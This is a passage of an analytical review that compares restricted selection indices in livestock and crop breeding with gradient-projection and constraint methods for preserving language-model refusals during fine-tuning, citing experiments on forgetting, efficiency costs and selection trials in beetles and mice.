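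*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) points out that earlier projection methods had used plain gradient descent. It reports severe forgetting when a model learned three games in sequence with Adam applied to projected gradients. To remedy this, it projects Adam's output instead.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, studied methods that remove only a fraction α of the gradient along protected directions. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and that estimate shrinks too. The learning rate along the protected directions therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − α), which counteracts the projection. In a model with 256 million weights and α set to 0.5, the predicted factor was 2 and the measured factor was 2.14.

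They repaired this by using the projected gradient for the direction of the step and the original gradient for Adam's size estimate. Across eight kinds of text, their forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the repair. But when the new text's gradients overlapped heavily with the protected directions, the repair at a fixed strength scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 without protection. The repair reduced forgetting there, to 9.4, only when α also fell as the overlap grew.

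*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) protects the strongest 99% of the singular directions of each weight matrix, on both its input and output sides. Chavan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 60 Adam steps on eight examples and measured how much its loss rose on unrelated sentences.

| Where the projection acts | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other sentences |
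| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Both gradient and update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Update, after Adam | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the update was best on both measures. Projecting both the gradient and the update also kept every change out of the protected directions, but it did more damage than projecting the gradient alone, so meeting the restriction exactly is evidently not enough to limit damage.

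Choosing the wrong inner product can be as harmful as choosing the wrong order. Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, used the inverse of the Fisher information as M. They rescaled both the new gradient and the protected gradients, then made the update orthogonal to the rescaled protected gradients. The update therefore satisfies (Mg)′d = 0, but keeping the behaviour fixed requires g′d = 0. In the two-number example, with Adam's M, the same procedure would increase the first-order harm from 0.10 to 0.15. When the task was reading digits with scrambled pixels, average forgetting was 58.7 points with their method and 4.2 with plain orthogonal gradient descent.

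*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the published formula closest to the restricted index. The formula rescales the gradient with the inverse Fisher information for the new task, and projects against old gradients after multiplying them by the Fisher information for the old tasks. But it omits M from the term that corresponds to g′Mt, because Garg and colleagues tried to match the raw gradient instead of the rescaled one. The update therefore doesn't generally satisfy its own orthogonality condition. They still report strong results on standard image tasks, so an approximate restriction can be useful.

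### A case where the wrong order did better

In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of what the algebra suggests. They trained low-rank adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct to label film reviews with code letters, while trying to preserve the model's answers to older questions. They applied a one-sided restriction either to the average loss on 48 old examples or separately to four kinds of question: factual, formatting, multilingual and arithmetic. They recomputed the protected gradients at every step. The model had answered every question correctly before training. The table shows the share of those old answers that survived, averaged over eight runs.

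| Restriction | Applied | First test (23 questions) | Second test (120 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Average loss | Before Adam | 97.8% | 54.6% |
| Average loss | After Adam | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| Four separate losses | Before Adam | 96.7% | 77.4% |
| Four separate losses | After Adam | 70.7% | 24.3% |

The updates projected after Adam met their condition throughout training, so the failure was not numerical. It arose partly because a first-order condition ignores curvature. Ma and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to half the squared length of w, where every step at right angles to the gradient makes w longer. If each step is a tenth as long as w, the loss is 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps, even though the first-order change was zero each time. The 48 examples may also have been a poor guide to the test questions.

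That doesn't explain why projecting before Adam worked so well. It may have acted as extra training on the old questions rather than as a restriction. In seven of the eight runs with a single restriction before Adam, the loss on a separate set of old questions was lower on average during training than at the start. With projection after Adam, it was higher in all eight. The answers were also unstable. Survival on the first test fell to 30% after 16 updates and was still only 37% after 64, but recovered to 97.8% by the end.

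Ma and colleagues protected at most four directions, while Chavan and colleagues protected thousands in each matrix. Protecting so few directions exactly may matter less, because they cover little of what the model could forget. Neither group measured refusals, so a developer would need to test both orders on safety data.

### Where the likeness ends

*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) notes that no selection can occur if all members of a population are identical. Gradient descent, by contrast, works on a single model, and the noisy copies used to explain the neural tangent covariance are imaginary. A developer can also choose M by choosing an optimiser, whereas a breeder has to work with the G and P of the herd.

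This difference matters for behaviours that hardly vary. If a refusal probability p depends on one weight through the logistic function, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but 0.0099 when p is 99%. The gradient available to a projection method is therefore very small when a refusal is reliable. In a herd, a trait with no genetic variation stays the same until mutation or new animals introduce some. A model's refusals are less secure because the slope grows as soon as the probability starts to fall.

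Breeders estimate genetic covariances from relatives, often with large errors. A developer can compute the gradient for any chosen example almost exactly, and may not need many examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that SafeGrad reached a harmful score of 3.5% with only 20 examples. The uncertainty is whether the examples represent the requests users will make. A breeder can reduce the error in a covariance by recording more animals of the same kind, but adding similar examples won't reveal a type of harmful request that the set leaves out.

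Fine-tuning also has far more adjustable quantities than a selection index. In the pig index, a single restriction fixed the ratio of the weights. Chavan and colleagues' method leaves only about 1,700 of the 16.8 million dimensions in a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows free to change. Yet Qwen3-8B learned new subjects such as medicine and finance about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, provided that the method recomputed the protected directions every ten steps. Having so many dimensions also makes a single restriction weak, because the model can still change in millions of other directions.

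### Is gradient descent the finer tool?

A breeder must wait for useful variants to appear and can only choose among whole animals, each with thousands of other genes. Gradient descent computes a separate adjustment for every weight from each batch of examples. A language model can also represent complicated ideas, such as what its developers want, while a dog's genome contains no description of an ideal companion. Breeders and developers both choose what to reward, but on this view these differences should make training better at removing unwanted behaviour and keeping the rest.

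The argument is right that training can follow its objective precisely. A projected step can also satisfy hundreds of restrictions at once, which no index of a few traits could do. But precise control over weights does not give precise control over behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions weakened refusals, and Ma and colleagues' model lost most of its old answers even though every update met the restriction.

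The *DataShield* experiments suggest that a model can represent harm accurately without acting on it. Breeders have an advantage because they can measure the animals in each generation before choosing the next parents. Projection methods usually take hundreds of steps guided by a loss on a small reference set, without checking the model's answers. A developer could pause to test refusals more often, but this would slow training.

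### The assumptions compared

The table pairs the conditions behind a restricted index with their nearest counterparts in fine-tuning.

| Assumption in breeding | Counterpart in fine-tuning | How well the counterpart holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The breeder knows G and P | The developer knows the protected gradient and the optimiser's rescaling | Almost exactly for the chosen examples, but not for other prompts |
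| The herd has genetic variation in the desired direction | The task loss has a slope in a permitted direction | Usually, because a model has so many weights |
| Gene effects add up | Effects of weight changes add up | Only for small updates |
| Breeding values rise in a straight line with the index score | None, because the developer computes slopes directly instead of predicting them from measurements | Not needed |
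| Parents are chosen on the restricted index alone | The weights move by the projected update alone | Only if no later rescaling changes the update |
| The restriction covers the average of the offspring | The restriction covers the average loss on the reference set | Individual refusals can still change, unless the method protects each prompt separately |
| The calculation covers one generation | The calculation covers one training step | Curvature adds up over many steps, even with fresh gradients |

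## What does the restriction cost, and would a weight on safety do better?

A restriction slows progress when the change a breeder or developer wants overlaps with the change they have ruled out. The same formula gives the loss for both a selection index and a training step. It is harder to say whether the loss is worth accepting, and some breeders think restricted indices should hardly ever be used.

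### How much progress one restriction costs

A training step d lowers the task loss by about −t·d, where t is the task gradient. Among all steps of the same length, the one that points directly against t lowers the loss most. A step at an angle to that direction achieves a smaller share, equal to the cosine of the angle. If c is the cosine between t and the protected gradient g, the best permitted step lies at an angle whose cosine is √(1 − c²), so

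share of progress kept = √(1 − c²)

The share of 1 − c² given in the third section applies at a fixed learning rate, because projection also shortens the step by a factor of √(1 − c²). A higher learning rate restores the length. In breeding, selection intensity corresponds to step length, and rescaling the index weights makes no difference.

The formula for an index starts from the expected gain in merit, which *Identification of Spring Wheat with Superior Agronomic Performance under Contrasting Nitrogen Managements* writes as

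R = kσρ

Here k is the selection intensity (i in the earlier sections), σ is the standard deviation of merit, and ρ is the correlation between merit and the index. In a given herd at a given intensity, the choice of index affects only ρ. The ordinary index has the highest ρ. Any other index has that value multiplied by its own correlation with the ordinary index, and a correlation is a cosine. The protected direction is P⁻¹D, the index that best predicts the restricted trait. So c is the correlation between the scores on that index and the scores on the ordinary one:

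c = D′b / √(D′P⁻¹D · b′Pb)

In the pig example this is 0.110/0.167, or 0.66. The restriction keeps 75% of the progress, which matches the fall in growth from 0.409 to 0.308. Neither the genetic correlation of 0.5 nor the phenotypic correlation of 0.3 alone would have given the right answer.

The strongest conflict Yi and colleagues measured for SafeGrad was a cosine of −0.16, at which projection keeps 98.7% of the progress. A developer could make up the loss with about 1.3% more steps, whereas the pig breeder would need a third more generations.

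The SafeGrad figure is only a guide, because Yi and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam. When an optimiser rescales the gradient by a matrix M, the cosine should be calculated with g′Mt in place of g·t, and likewise for the other inner products. In the last section's example, the task gradient was (1, −3) and the protected gradient was (1, 2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.71, which suggests that projection keeps 71% of the progress. With Adam's M, the cosine is −0.33 and projection keeps 94%. The ordinary cosine overstates the loss here but can understate it in other cases, so published cosines don't show how much progress a restriction loses under Adam.

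The formula also describes how fast the task loss falls, not how low it can eventually go. In the two-weight model, projection keeps only 32% of the progress at the first step, but the task loss can still reach zero with the sum of the weights held fixed. A restriction permanently harms task performance only if the permitted set contains no good solution, and we can't tell whether it does from the angle at one step.

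### When several restrictions become expensive

With several restrictions, c² becomes the share of the task gradient that the protected gradients jointly account for. Let r list the cosines between the task gradient and each protected gradient, and let Γ be the table of cosines among the protected gradients. Then

share of progress kept = √(1 − r′Γ⁻¹r)

Statisticians call r′Γ⁻¹r the squared multiple correlation. If the protected gradients are at right angles to each other, it equals the sum of the squared cosines. Ten such gradients, each with a cosine of 0.16, would leave 86% of the progress, and 39 would leave 4%.

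Protecting the same direction twice reduces progress on the task no more than protecting it once, but protecting two similar directions can reduce it a lot if the task gradient points partly along one and partly against the other. Suppose two protected gradients have a cosine of 0.9, and the task gradient has a cosine of 0.16 with one and −0.16 with the other. Protecting both leaves 70% of the progress, compared with 97% if the two protected gradients were at right angles. This could happen to a developer who protects both refusals of harmful requests and answers to similar-looking harmless ones, because Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for refusing the two kinds of prompt resemble each other.

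The loss also depends on how many quantities can be adjusted. If the protected directions are unrelated to the task, k restrictions on n quantities remove a share k/n of the squared gradient on average, and progress scales with the square root of what remains. Four restrictions on a five-trait index would leave 45% of the progress, while 200 restrictions on a million weights would remove only about 0.01%. Extreme restriction may still be tolerable in fine-tuning, where it is easy to take more steps. Chavan and colleagues' method would keep only 1% of the progress from a step in a random direction, yet their model learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary training.

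A beef cattle index shows how quickly restrictions can use up the room for improvement. In *Selection index for beef cattle that maximizes overall growth*, Togashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) described a steer's growth curve with five coefficients, using assumed data for Japanese Black cattle. They wanted as much growth as possible, but with calves 2.5 kg lighter at birth to make calving safer. They then also fixed the genetic gain at up to three later ages. The table shows the expected gain summed over every week of growth except the constrained ones, so it is much larger than the gain in any one animal's final weight.

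| Ages with a fixed gain | Selection intensity 0.5 | Selection intensity 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth | 2,277 kg | 4,719 kg |
| Birth and 128 weeks | 1,924 kg | 3,719 kg |
| Birth, 66 and 128 weeks | 1,695 kg | 1,923 kg |
| Birth, 43, 87 and 128 weeks | 1,557 kg | 1,652 kg |

With four ages fixed, doubling the selection intensity added only 6%, because the constraints left the curve almost no freedom to change, and fixing a fifth age would have determined it completely.

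These results also allow a check on the formula. Togashi and colleagues calculated a second index that lowers birth weight by 2.5 kg with the least possible selection, so it points directly against the protected direction. It changed total growth by −127 kg, compared with +369 kg for an unrestricted index at the same low intensity. The ratio of these changes gives c = 0.34, so holding birth weight constant would keep 94% of the growth. Lowering birth weight by a set amount also uses up some of the selection. The same geometry predicts that 88% of the growth then remains at an intensity of 0.5 and 91% at 1.0, which matches the published totals.

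### What breeders have lost

In breeding, a restriction can remove anywhere from none to more than half of the possible gain. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, calculated the expected yearly gain from several indices for two hypothetical wheat traits with equal variances and equal economic weights. The unrestricted Smith-Hazel index gave 13.5% more gain than the restricted index when the genetic correlation between the traits was −0.5, and 112.2% more when the correlation was +0.5.

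The formula explains most of this. If the breeder could measure breeding values perfectly, c² would be (1 + r)/2, where r is now the genetic correlation. The unrestricted index would then gain 15% more than the restricted one when r is −0.5, and 100% more when r is +0.5.

The loss was largest when improving one trait also improved the other, because the restriction blocked an improvement that the breeder wanted and would have got anyway. Requiring only that the second trait not fall would have caused no loss in either case. These figures are therefore a reason for caution about holding a *valuable* trait fixed in both directions, but they are less informative about how much is lost by preventing harm.

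Marulanda and colleagues also used estimates from real hybrid wheat. The table shows the expected yearly gains when breeders first select on DNA and then in field trials. Yield and total value are in decitonnes (100 kg) per hectare, protein is in percentage points, and sedimentation volume, a measure of baking quality, is in millilitres.

| Second trait | Index | Yield | Second trait | Total value |
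| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein | Smith-Hazel | +1.05 | −0.06 | 1.05 |
| Protein | Restricted | +0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sedimentation volume | Smith-Hazel | +1.01 | +0.21 | 1.03 |
| Sedimentation volume | Restricted | +1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |

Holding protein fixed reduced the total value by about 10%. Holding sedimentation volume fixed caused no visible loss, because its genetic correlation with yield was weak (−0.18) and it had little value in the index.

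Experiments with oats have given mixed results. Rosielle and Frey, whom Marulanda and colleagues cite, found similar losses in realised gain when they applied a restricted index to positively correlated traits. Dolan (1996), in *Multiple-Trait Selection in a Recurrent Selection Population in Oat (Avena-Sativa L)*, compared several indices with selection for yield alone. Higher-yielding oats tended to be taller and to flower later, and the indices were meant to stop those traits from getting worse. Compared with selection for yield alone, the realised gain in total worth was 15% higher with the restricted index and 14% higher with the Smith index, and the loss of yield was negligible with both. The one-point difference is too small to rank the two indices, but the restriction clearly wasn't a burden here.

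Results for Kenyan chickens are harder to interpret. In *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues (2024) calculated gains for meat birds with and without a restriction on metabolic weight, which reflects how much feed a bird needs to maintain itself. With the restriction, the expected gain per generation rose from 62 to 136 grams for live weight and from 0.72 to 1.30 grams for egg weight, but fell from 0.73 to 0.40 grams for daily growth.

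A restriction can raise the gain in a single trait, as it did for wheat yield in the table, but it can't raise total value above that of the best unrestricted index. Live weight has by far the highest economic value in this breeding goal, so the restriction alone can't have doubled its gain. Miyumo and colleagues calculated the two sets of figures differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. Their restricted index was a desired-gains index with a target of 746 grams of live weight for every 2.18 grams of daily growth, and the resulting gains were nearly in that proportion.

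Their restricted indices took more generations to reach the goals when there were more targets. For laying hens, an index that targeted only earlier laying and more eggs needed 7.9 generations. Adding targets for feed intake, feed efficiency and two antibody levels raised this to 15.3.

### The case against restricted indices

Gibson and Kennedy (1990), in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*, concluded that breeders should avoid constrained indices when the aim is profit. They showed that every such index, not only Kempthorne and Nordskog's, has implied economic weights. If the index covers the same traits as the breeding goal, solving the formula Pb = Gw backwards gives them:

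w = G⁻¹Pb

In the pig example, the breeder selects as though one extra unit of backfat were as bad as losing 0.66 units of growth. If the true weights are known and linear, the ordinary index that uses them is optimal by definition. The restricted index matches it only when the implied weights are right.

The next table shows what the pig breeder loses when they are wrong. Gains are in units of growth, per unit of selection intensity, and include the value of any change in backfat.

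| True value of one unit of backfat | Gain with the best index | Gain with the restriction | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.409 | 0.308 | 75% |
| −0.3 | 0.341 | 0.308 | 90% |
| −0.66 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 100% |
| −1 | 0.338 | 0.308 | 91% |
| −2 | 0.629 | 0.308 | 49% |

The restriction does well over a fairly wide range of prices. It fails badly if backfat is so harmful that the breeder should be reducing it, because the restriction allows no change. Gibson and Kennedy found examples in the literature in which a constrained index could lose much of the potential profit.

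The objection is convincing only if breeders can find the true weights, and Gibson and Kennedy argued that they always can. Breeders can estimate uncertain weights and then test how much the result depends on them. The wheat study suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Its restriction reduced yield by 0.10 decitonnes to prevent a loss of 0.06 points of protein, or about 1.7 decitonnes per point. Marulanda and colleagues valued a point at only 0.12 decitonnes, so the restriction looks very wasteful.

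But the weight of 0.12 comes from dividing the premium for better-quality grain, €2 per decitonne, by the basic price of €17.23 per decitonne. A farmer earns that premium on the whole harvest, so at 80 decitonnes per hectare it comes to €160, the price of more than nine extra decitonnes. If one more point of protein were enough to earn the premium, the restriction would be well worth its cost. A plausible change in how the breeder calculates this one weight therefore reverses the verdict on the restriction.

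### When a breeder can't name a price

Braskamp (1980) wrote in *Selection Index for Desired Gains* that it is sometimes impossible to find unique economic weights. He suggested that breeders could then choose an index by comparing the changes each is expected to produce.

Uncertainty about the price alone doesn't justify a restriction, though. The expected gain from an index is a weighted sum of the trait changes, so a breeder who wants the highest average profit should use the average of the plausible prices. If the price of backfat is equally likely to be −0.3 or −1, the breeder should use −0.65, which gives almost the same index as the restriction. If the average were −0.2, the best index would allow backfat to rise. A restriction makes more sense for a breeder who wants to avoid a bad outcome, because its result in the table is 0.308 whatever the price of backfat.

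Breeders can combine the two approaches. *Multivariate genomic analysis and optimal contributions selection predicts high genetic gains* describes an index for African beans. Its initial weights were based on market prices, with a 15% bonus for beans that cook 10% faster and a 10% bonus for 10% more iron and zinc. The breeders then adjusted the weights towards the changes they wanted, using a program called DESIRE that displays the expected response for different weights. The final weights are explicit, so anyone who thinks one is absurd can object to it.

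Prices can also change as a trait changes. Suppose a buyer rejects pigs with backfat above a set limit. If the limit is two standard deviations above the herd's average, a small rise in the average pushes few pigs over it. If the limit is only one standard deviation above, the same rise pushes over more than four times as many. Selecting the top tenth on the ordinary index raises average backfat by 0.47 standard deviations in one generation. If the limit starts two standard deviations above the average, that more than doubles the loss from a further small rise.

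Gibson and Kennedy replied that an index with the right linear weights for the current herd comes very close to the optimum even then. That seems right if the breeder recalculates the weights every generation. Yamada answered that a fair comparison requires building both indices for the same profit function and following them over several generations, because the gains from an economic index change as selection continues.

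Neither argument settles what to do when a limit comes from a rule instead of a judgement of value. A breeder may have to keep a trait within a legal standard however profitable it would be to exceed it. A linear weight can't guarantee this, because a large enough gain in other traits will always outweigh the loss in that one.

### Pricing refusals

The corresponding choice in fine-tuning is between restricting the safety loss and adding it to the task loss with a weight:

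minimise T + λS

A KL penalty works the same way, with the KL loss as S. As in breeding, a projected step implies a weight on safety. Here that weight is λ = −(t·g)/(g·g), which is 1.5 in the two-weight example. Gibson and Kennedy's argument therefore applies, and if the developer knew the right weight, using it directly would be better.

The right weight is much harder to find for refusals than for backfat, which has a market price. The two losses measure how well the model predicts certain texts, and nobody cares about those numbers for their own sake. Sun and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the *alignment tax*, which they define as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Such scores are often impossible to differentiate or take a lot of computation, so developers have to control a loss instead and hope that the score improves with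 it. A single weight on the average loss also values every refusal equally, although helping someone make a weapon is far worse than writing a rude joke.

A fixed weight has another weakness when refusals are reliable. The gradient of S is then tiny, so the safety term has little effect on the update. Suppose the safety gradient in the two-weight example were (0.01, 0.01) instead of (1, 1). Projection would give the same update as before, since it uses only the gradient's direction. A weighted loss would need λ = 150 to match it. With λ = 1.5, the safety term would barely change the first steps and would start to work only after refusals had begun to weaken. However, the direction of a tiny gradient is easily lost in rounding errors or small-batch noise, which is a disadvantage for projection.

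A limit can also reach compromises that no fixed weight can. Suppose training could produce three models:

| Model | Task loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

B has a lower weighted loss than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower weighted loss than C only if λ is below 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so minimising a weighted loss always selects A or C. A developer who accepts a safety loss of up to 6 and minimises the task loss gets B. No one knows whether real language models have gaps like this between their best compromises, but nothing in their training rules it out.

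A weight is better when safety can be improved with little loss of task progress. It keeps pushing S down for as long as the benefit outweighs that loss, whereas a restriction only requires that S not rise. SafeGrad uses both. A developer who prefers a pure restriction can still learn from Gibson and Kennedy by recording λ at each step, which requires no extra gradients. A very high λ would mean that training is losing a lot of task progress to prevent a tiny change in refusals.

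### Limiting how many refusals get worse

Both the weighted loss and the usual restriction control the average loss over the safety set. Suppose the set has 100 examples, and fine-tuning leaves the loss unchanged on 95 but raises it by 1.9 on each of the other five. The average rises by 0.095, which is within a limit of 0.1, even though the probability of the desired answer to each of those five prompts has fallen by 85%.

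Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of examples that get noticeably worse. For each safety example, let Δ be the rise in its loss since the start of fine-tuning. They require

share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

and set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. Engineers call this a chance constraint. The share changes in jumps as examples cross the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother function that is never smaller, the average of

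max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

If this average is at most 5%, so is the true share. At each step, the method uses a first-order estimate to check whether the ordinary task update would break the limit. If it would, the method makes the smallest correction that would satisfy the limit, by adding the gradient of the constraint with exactly the weight required. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. The method thus sets a weight on safety, as projection does, but only when the limit would otherwise be broken. If a batch is already over the limit, the correction has to bring it back within the limit.

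With their settings of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the function simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), and the method limits the average rise to 0.005, counting any fall as zero. Improvements on some examples therefore can't offset damage to others. The limit is also very strict, since among 100 examples it allows at most five to worsen by 0.1, or one by 0.5. But every example that has worsened gets the same weight in the correction, however much it has worsened. Entesari and Fazlyab also derive an exponential version that would concentrate on the worst examples. With β = 10, it would give an example that had worsened by 0.3 about seven times the weight of one that had worsened by 0.1.

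They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first aligned each model by training it on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. Then they fine-tuned it for 20 passes on 1,000 task examples, half of them harmful, and had a classifier judge its answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The harmful score stayed within about two points of the aligned model's in every test, and it hardly depended on the amount of harmful data. When Qwen-3.5-4B learned to classify film reviews, raising the harmful share from 5% to 50% raised the score from 31.1% to 34.0%. With plain fine-tuning, the score rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

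Staying close to the aligned model was not always desirable, because the first stage had raised Llama's harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6% and the method kept it there.

The method was designed to control the most harmful answers, and the evidence on them is mixed. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the overall harmful score did not rise, but the classifier's harm probability for the answer at the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. The constraint applies to the probabilities of fixed answers in the safety set, while this measure depends on what the model writes in reply to new prompts.

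The main comparison also has no version that replaces the chance constraint with a limit on the ordinary average, or with a fixed weight, and leaves everything else unchanged. It therefore shows that the whole method compares well with other defences, but not how much the chance constraint contributed. The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step. Entesari and Fazlyab describe a faster alternative that adjusts a weight during training but gives up part of the guarantee at each step.

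### Do easy tasks hide the cost?

Many tests of these methods use sentiment or topic classification, which a modern language model can do almost perfectly before any fine-tuning. Such tests can be misleading, as the table shows for Qwen-3.5-4B, with results averaged over three runs with 50% harmful data.

| Method | Harmful score, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews | Harmful score, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
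| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On film reviews, the chance constraint appears to lower accuracy by less than two points. On maths problems, it achieved only about a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning. Safe LoRA looks nearly as good as the other methods on film reviews, but its maths accuracy ended below its starting point. SafeGrad improved maths accuracy much more, but its harmful score rose by more than 14 points.

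The loss on maths is far greater than the efficiency formula predicts. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of only −0.09 between task and safety gradients with 50% harmful data. At that cosine, projection would keep 99.6% of the progress. The loss is probably greater because the formula covers one step, while the chance constraint strictly limits the total change over 20 passes. Once the model reaches that limit, many steps may go towards repairing the safety loss instead of learning maths.

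The size of the loss is uncertain. Accuracy with the chance constraint had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method reached 26.8% on GSM8K, compared with 35.5% for plain fine-tuning. On Qwen-3.5-9B, it did slightly better than plain fine-tuning, at 32.5% against 30.0%. The maths scores are strangely low for such capable models, perhaps because the test cut answers off after 256 tokens. Plain fine-tuning may have partly taught the models to answer briefly.

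News classification was even less informative than film reviews. The original Qwen-3.5-4B classified all 200 test articles correctly. The first training stage reduced this to 89.0%, and plain fine-tuning on 1,000 examples did not change it, so a defence that prevented the model from learning anything would have matched that score.

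## What happened to restricted traits in real selection experiments?

Breeders use estimated covariances to build a restricted index that should cause no change in the restricted trait. Since the early 1960s, they have tested this prediction on beetles, mice and poultry. Some restricted traits stayed constant and others changed, and the selected trait often improved less than predicted.

These experiments need a control line and replicate lines. The control line lives in the same conditions as the selected lines, but its parents are chosen without regard to the traits under study. Subtracting its average from a selected line's average removes the effect of a hot summer or a better batch of feed. Replicate lines undergo the same selection separately, so differences between them show the effect of genetic drift, the chance changes in a small population's genes.

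### Flour beetles

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, becomes an adult in about a month, so a laboratory can breed many generations quickly. Okada and Hardin (*Genetics*, 1967 and 1970) selected beetles for 13 generations to change larval weight while holding adult weight constant. McCarthy and Doolittle (1977) report in *Effects of selection for independent changes in two highly correlated body weight* that the method worked in general, but that larval weight changed much less than expected and the high and low lines responded unequally. The genetic correlation between the two weights was 0.2 when estimated in the starting population and 0.4 when calculated from the responses to selection.

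Scheinberg, Bell and Anderson (1967) had less success when they tried, over ten generations, to change one of three traits (larval weight, development time and pupal weight) while holding the other two constant. In most cases the restricted traits changed anyway, and the selected traits responded much less than predicted. With two restrictions on three traits, the estimated covariances alone determine the proportions between the index weights, so nothing else in the index can reduce the effect of errors in those estimates.

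Campo and Villanueva (1987), in *Experimental comparison of restricted selection index and restricted independent culling levels*, ran two replicated experiments on beetles, keeping the top 10% in a single generation of selection. In one experiment they tried to raise adult weight without changing pupal weight, and in the other to increase egg laying without changing adult weight. Neither restricted trait changed significantly. The index increased the intended trait in both experiments.

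The experiments also tested independent culling levels, a simpler method that sets a separate threshold for each trait. This method increased egg laying less than the index did, and adult weight fell in the experiment meant to raise it. The genetic correlation between the two traits was higher in that experiment, which left less room to change one without the other.

A non-significant change after one generation is fairly weak evidence that a restriction works, because an error too small to detect in one generation can add up over ten.

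In an earlier experiment, Campo and Raya tried for six generations to move pupal and adult weight in opposite directions, although the two traits had a genetic correlation of 0.95. In the lines selected for heavier pupae and lighter adults, both weights rose. In the lines selected for the reverse, both fell. Of these four changes, only the rise in pupal weight was statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of the genetic variance in one trait is independent of the other (1 − 0.95²).

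Residual feed consumption is the feed an animal eats beyond what its size and growth would predict. Researchers selected *Tribolium* on this trait for four generations in four replicates, each with an unselected control. *Experimental comparison between selection for residual feed consumption and feed conversion ratio* reports that this criterion was equivalent to a restricted index and improved the feed conversion ratio more than selecting on the ratio itself.

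### Mice selected for weight at one age

McCarthy and Doolittle tried to change the weight of mice at 5 weeks of age without changing it at 10 weeks, and the other way round. They first selected separate lines for each weight alone. From the responses over seven generations they estimated the genetic parameters, which they used to build two indices:

- 1.6 × (5-week weight) − (10-week weight), to hold 10-week weight constant
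- (10-week weight) − (5-week weight), to hold 5-week weight constant

One line was selected for high scores and another for low scores for 14 generations, with 14 families per line. Two control lines averaged 20.3 grams at 5 weeks and 27.2 grams at 10 weeks and showed no trend. The table gives the average change per generation relative to the controls.

| Aim | 5-week weight | 10-week weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
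| Raise 5-week weight | +0.77 g | +0.93 g |
| Raise 5-week, hold 10-week | +0.13 g | +0.04 g |
| Lower 5-week weight | −0.42 g | −0.53 g |
| Lower 5-week, hold 10-week | −0.36 g | −0.25 g |
| Raise 10-week weight | +0.48 g | +0.80 g |
| Raise 10-week, hold 5-week | −0.07 g | +0.26 g |
| Lower 10-week weight | −0.40 g | −0.58 g |
| Lower 10-week, hold 5-week | −0.22 g | −0.41 g |

McCarthy and Doolittle's description of the index selection as "generally successful" fits the upward lines better than the downward ones. Neither restricted weight changed significantly in the upward lines, but both fell significantly in the downward lines. In the downward lines, 10-week weight fell by 0.25 grams per generation, or about 3.5 grams over the experiment, which is 13% of the control weight. The upward lines also gave up most of their progress on the selected weight, while the downward lines, where the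 restriction failed, kept most of theirs.

A wrong covariance can't fully explain this pattern, because it would push the restricted weight up in one line and down by a similar amount in the line selected the opposite way. The changes of +0.04 and −0.25 grams in 10-week weight combine a shared fall of about 0.10 grams with a shift of about 0.15 grams in the direction of selection. For 5-week weight, the shared fall is about 0.15 grams and the shift is about 0.08 grams.

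An underestimated genetic correlation would cause such shifts, and the index weights suggest that the correlation was underestimated. The second index's weights were in the ratio 1.1 to −1 before the researchers rounded them. For two traits, 1.6 times 1.1 equals one divided by the square of the assumed correlation, so that correlation must have been about 0.75. The estimate from 15 generations of selection for each weight alone was 0.91.

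The shared falls, which add up to about 1.5 and 2 grams, need another explanation. Drift may account for part of them, since the rate of inbreeding in the controls suggests that drift could easily move an average by nearly a gram in 14 generations.

McCarthy and Doolittle also tried independent culling. From each litter they took the two or three heaviest mice of each sex at 5 weeks, and bred from the one that was lightest at 10 weeks. Two such lines showed no significant change in either weight after about 20 generations. Two lines selected the opposite way became lighter at 5 weeks, as intended, but in one of them 10-week weight also fell significantly.

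### Mice selected for body fat

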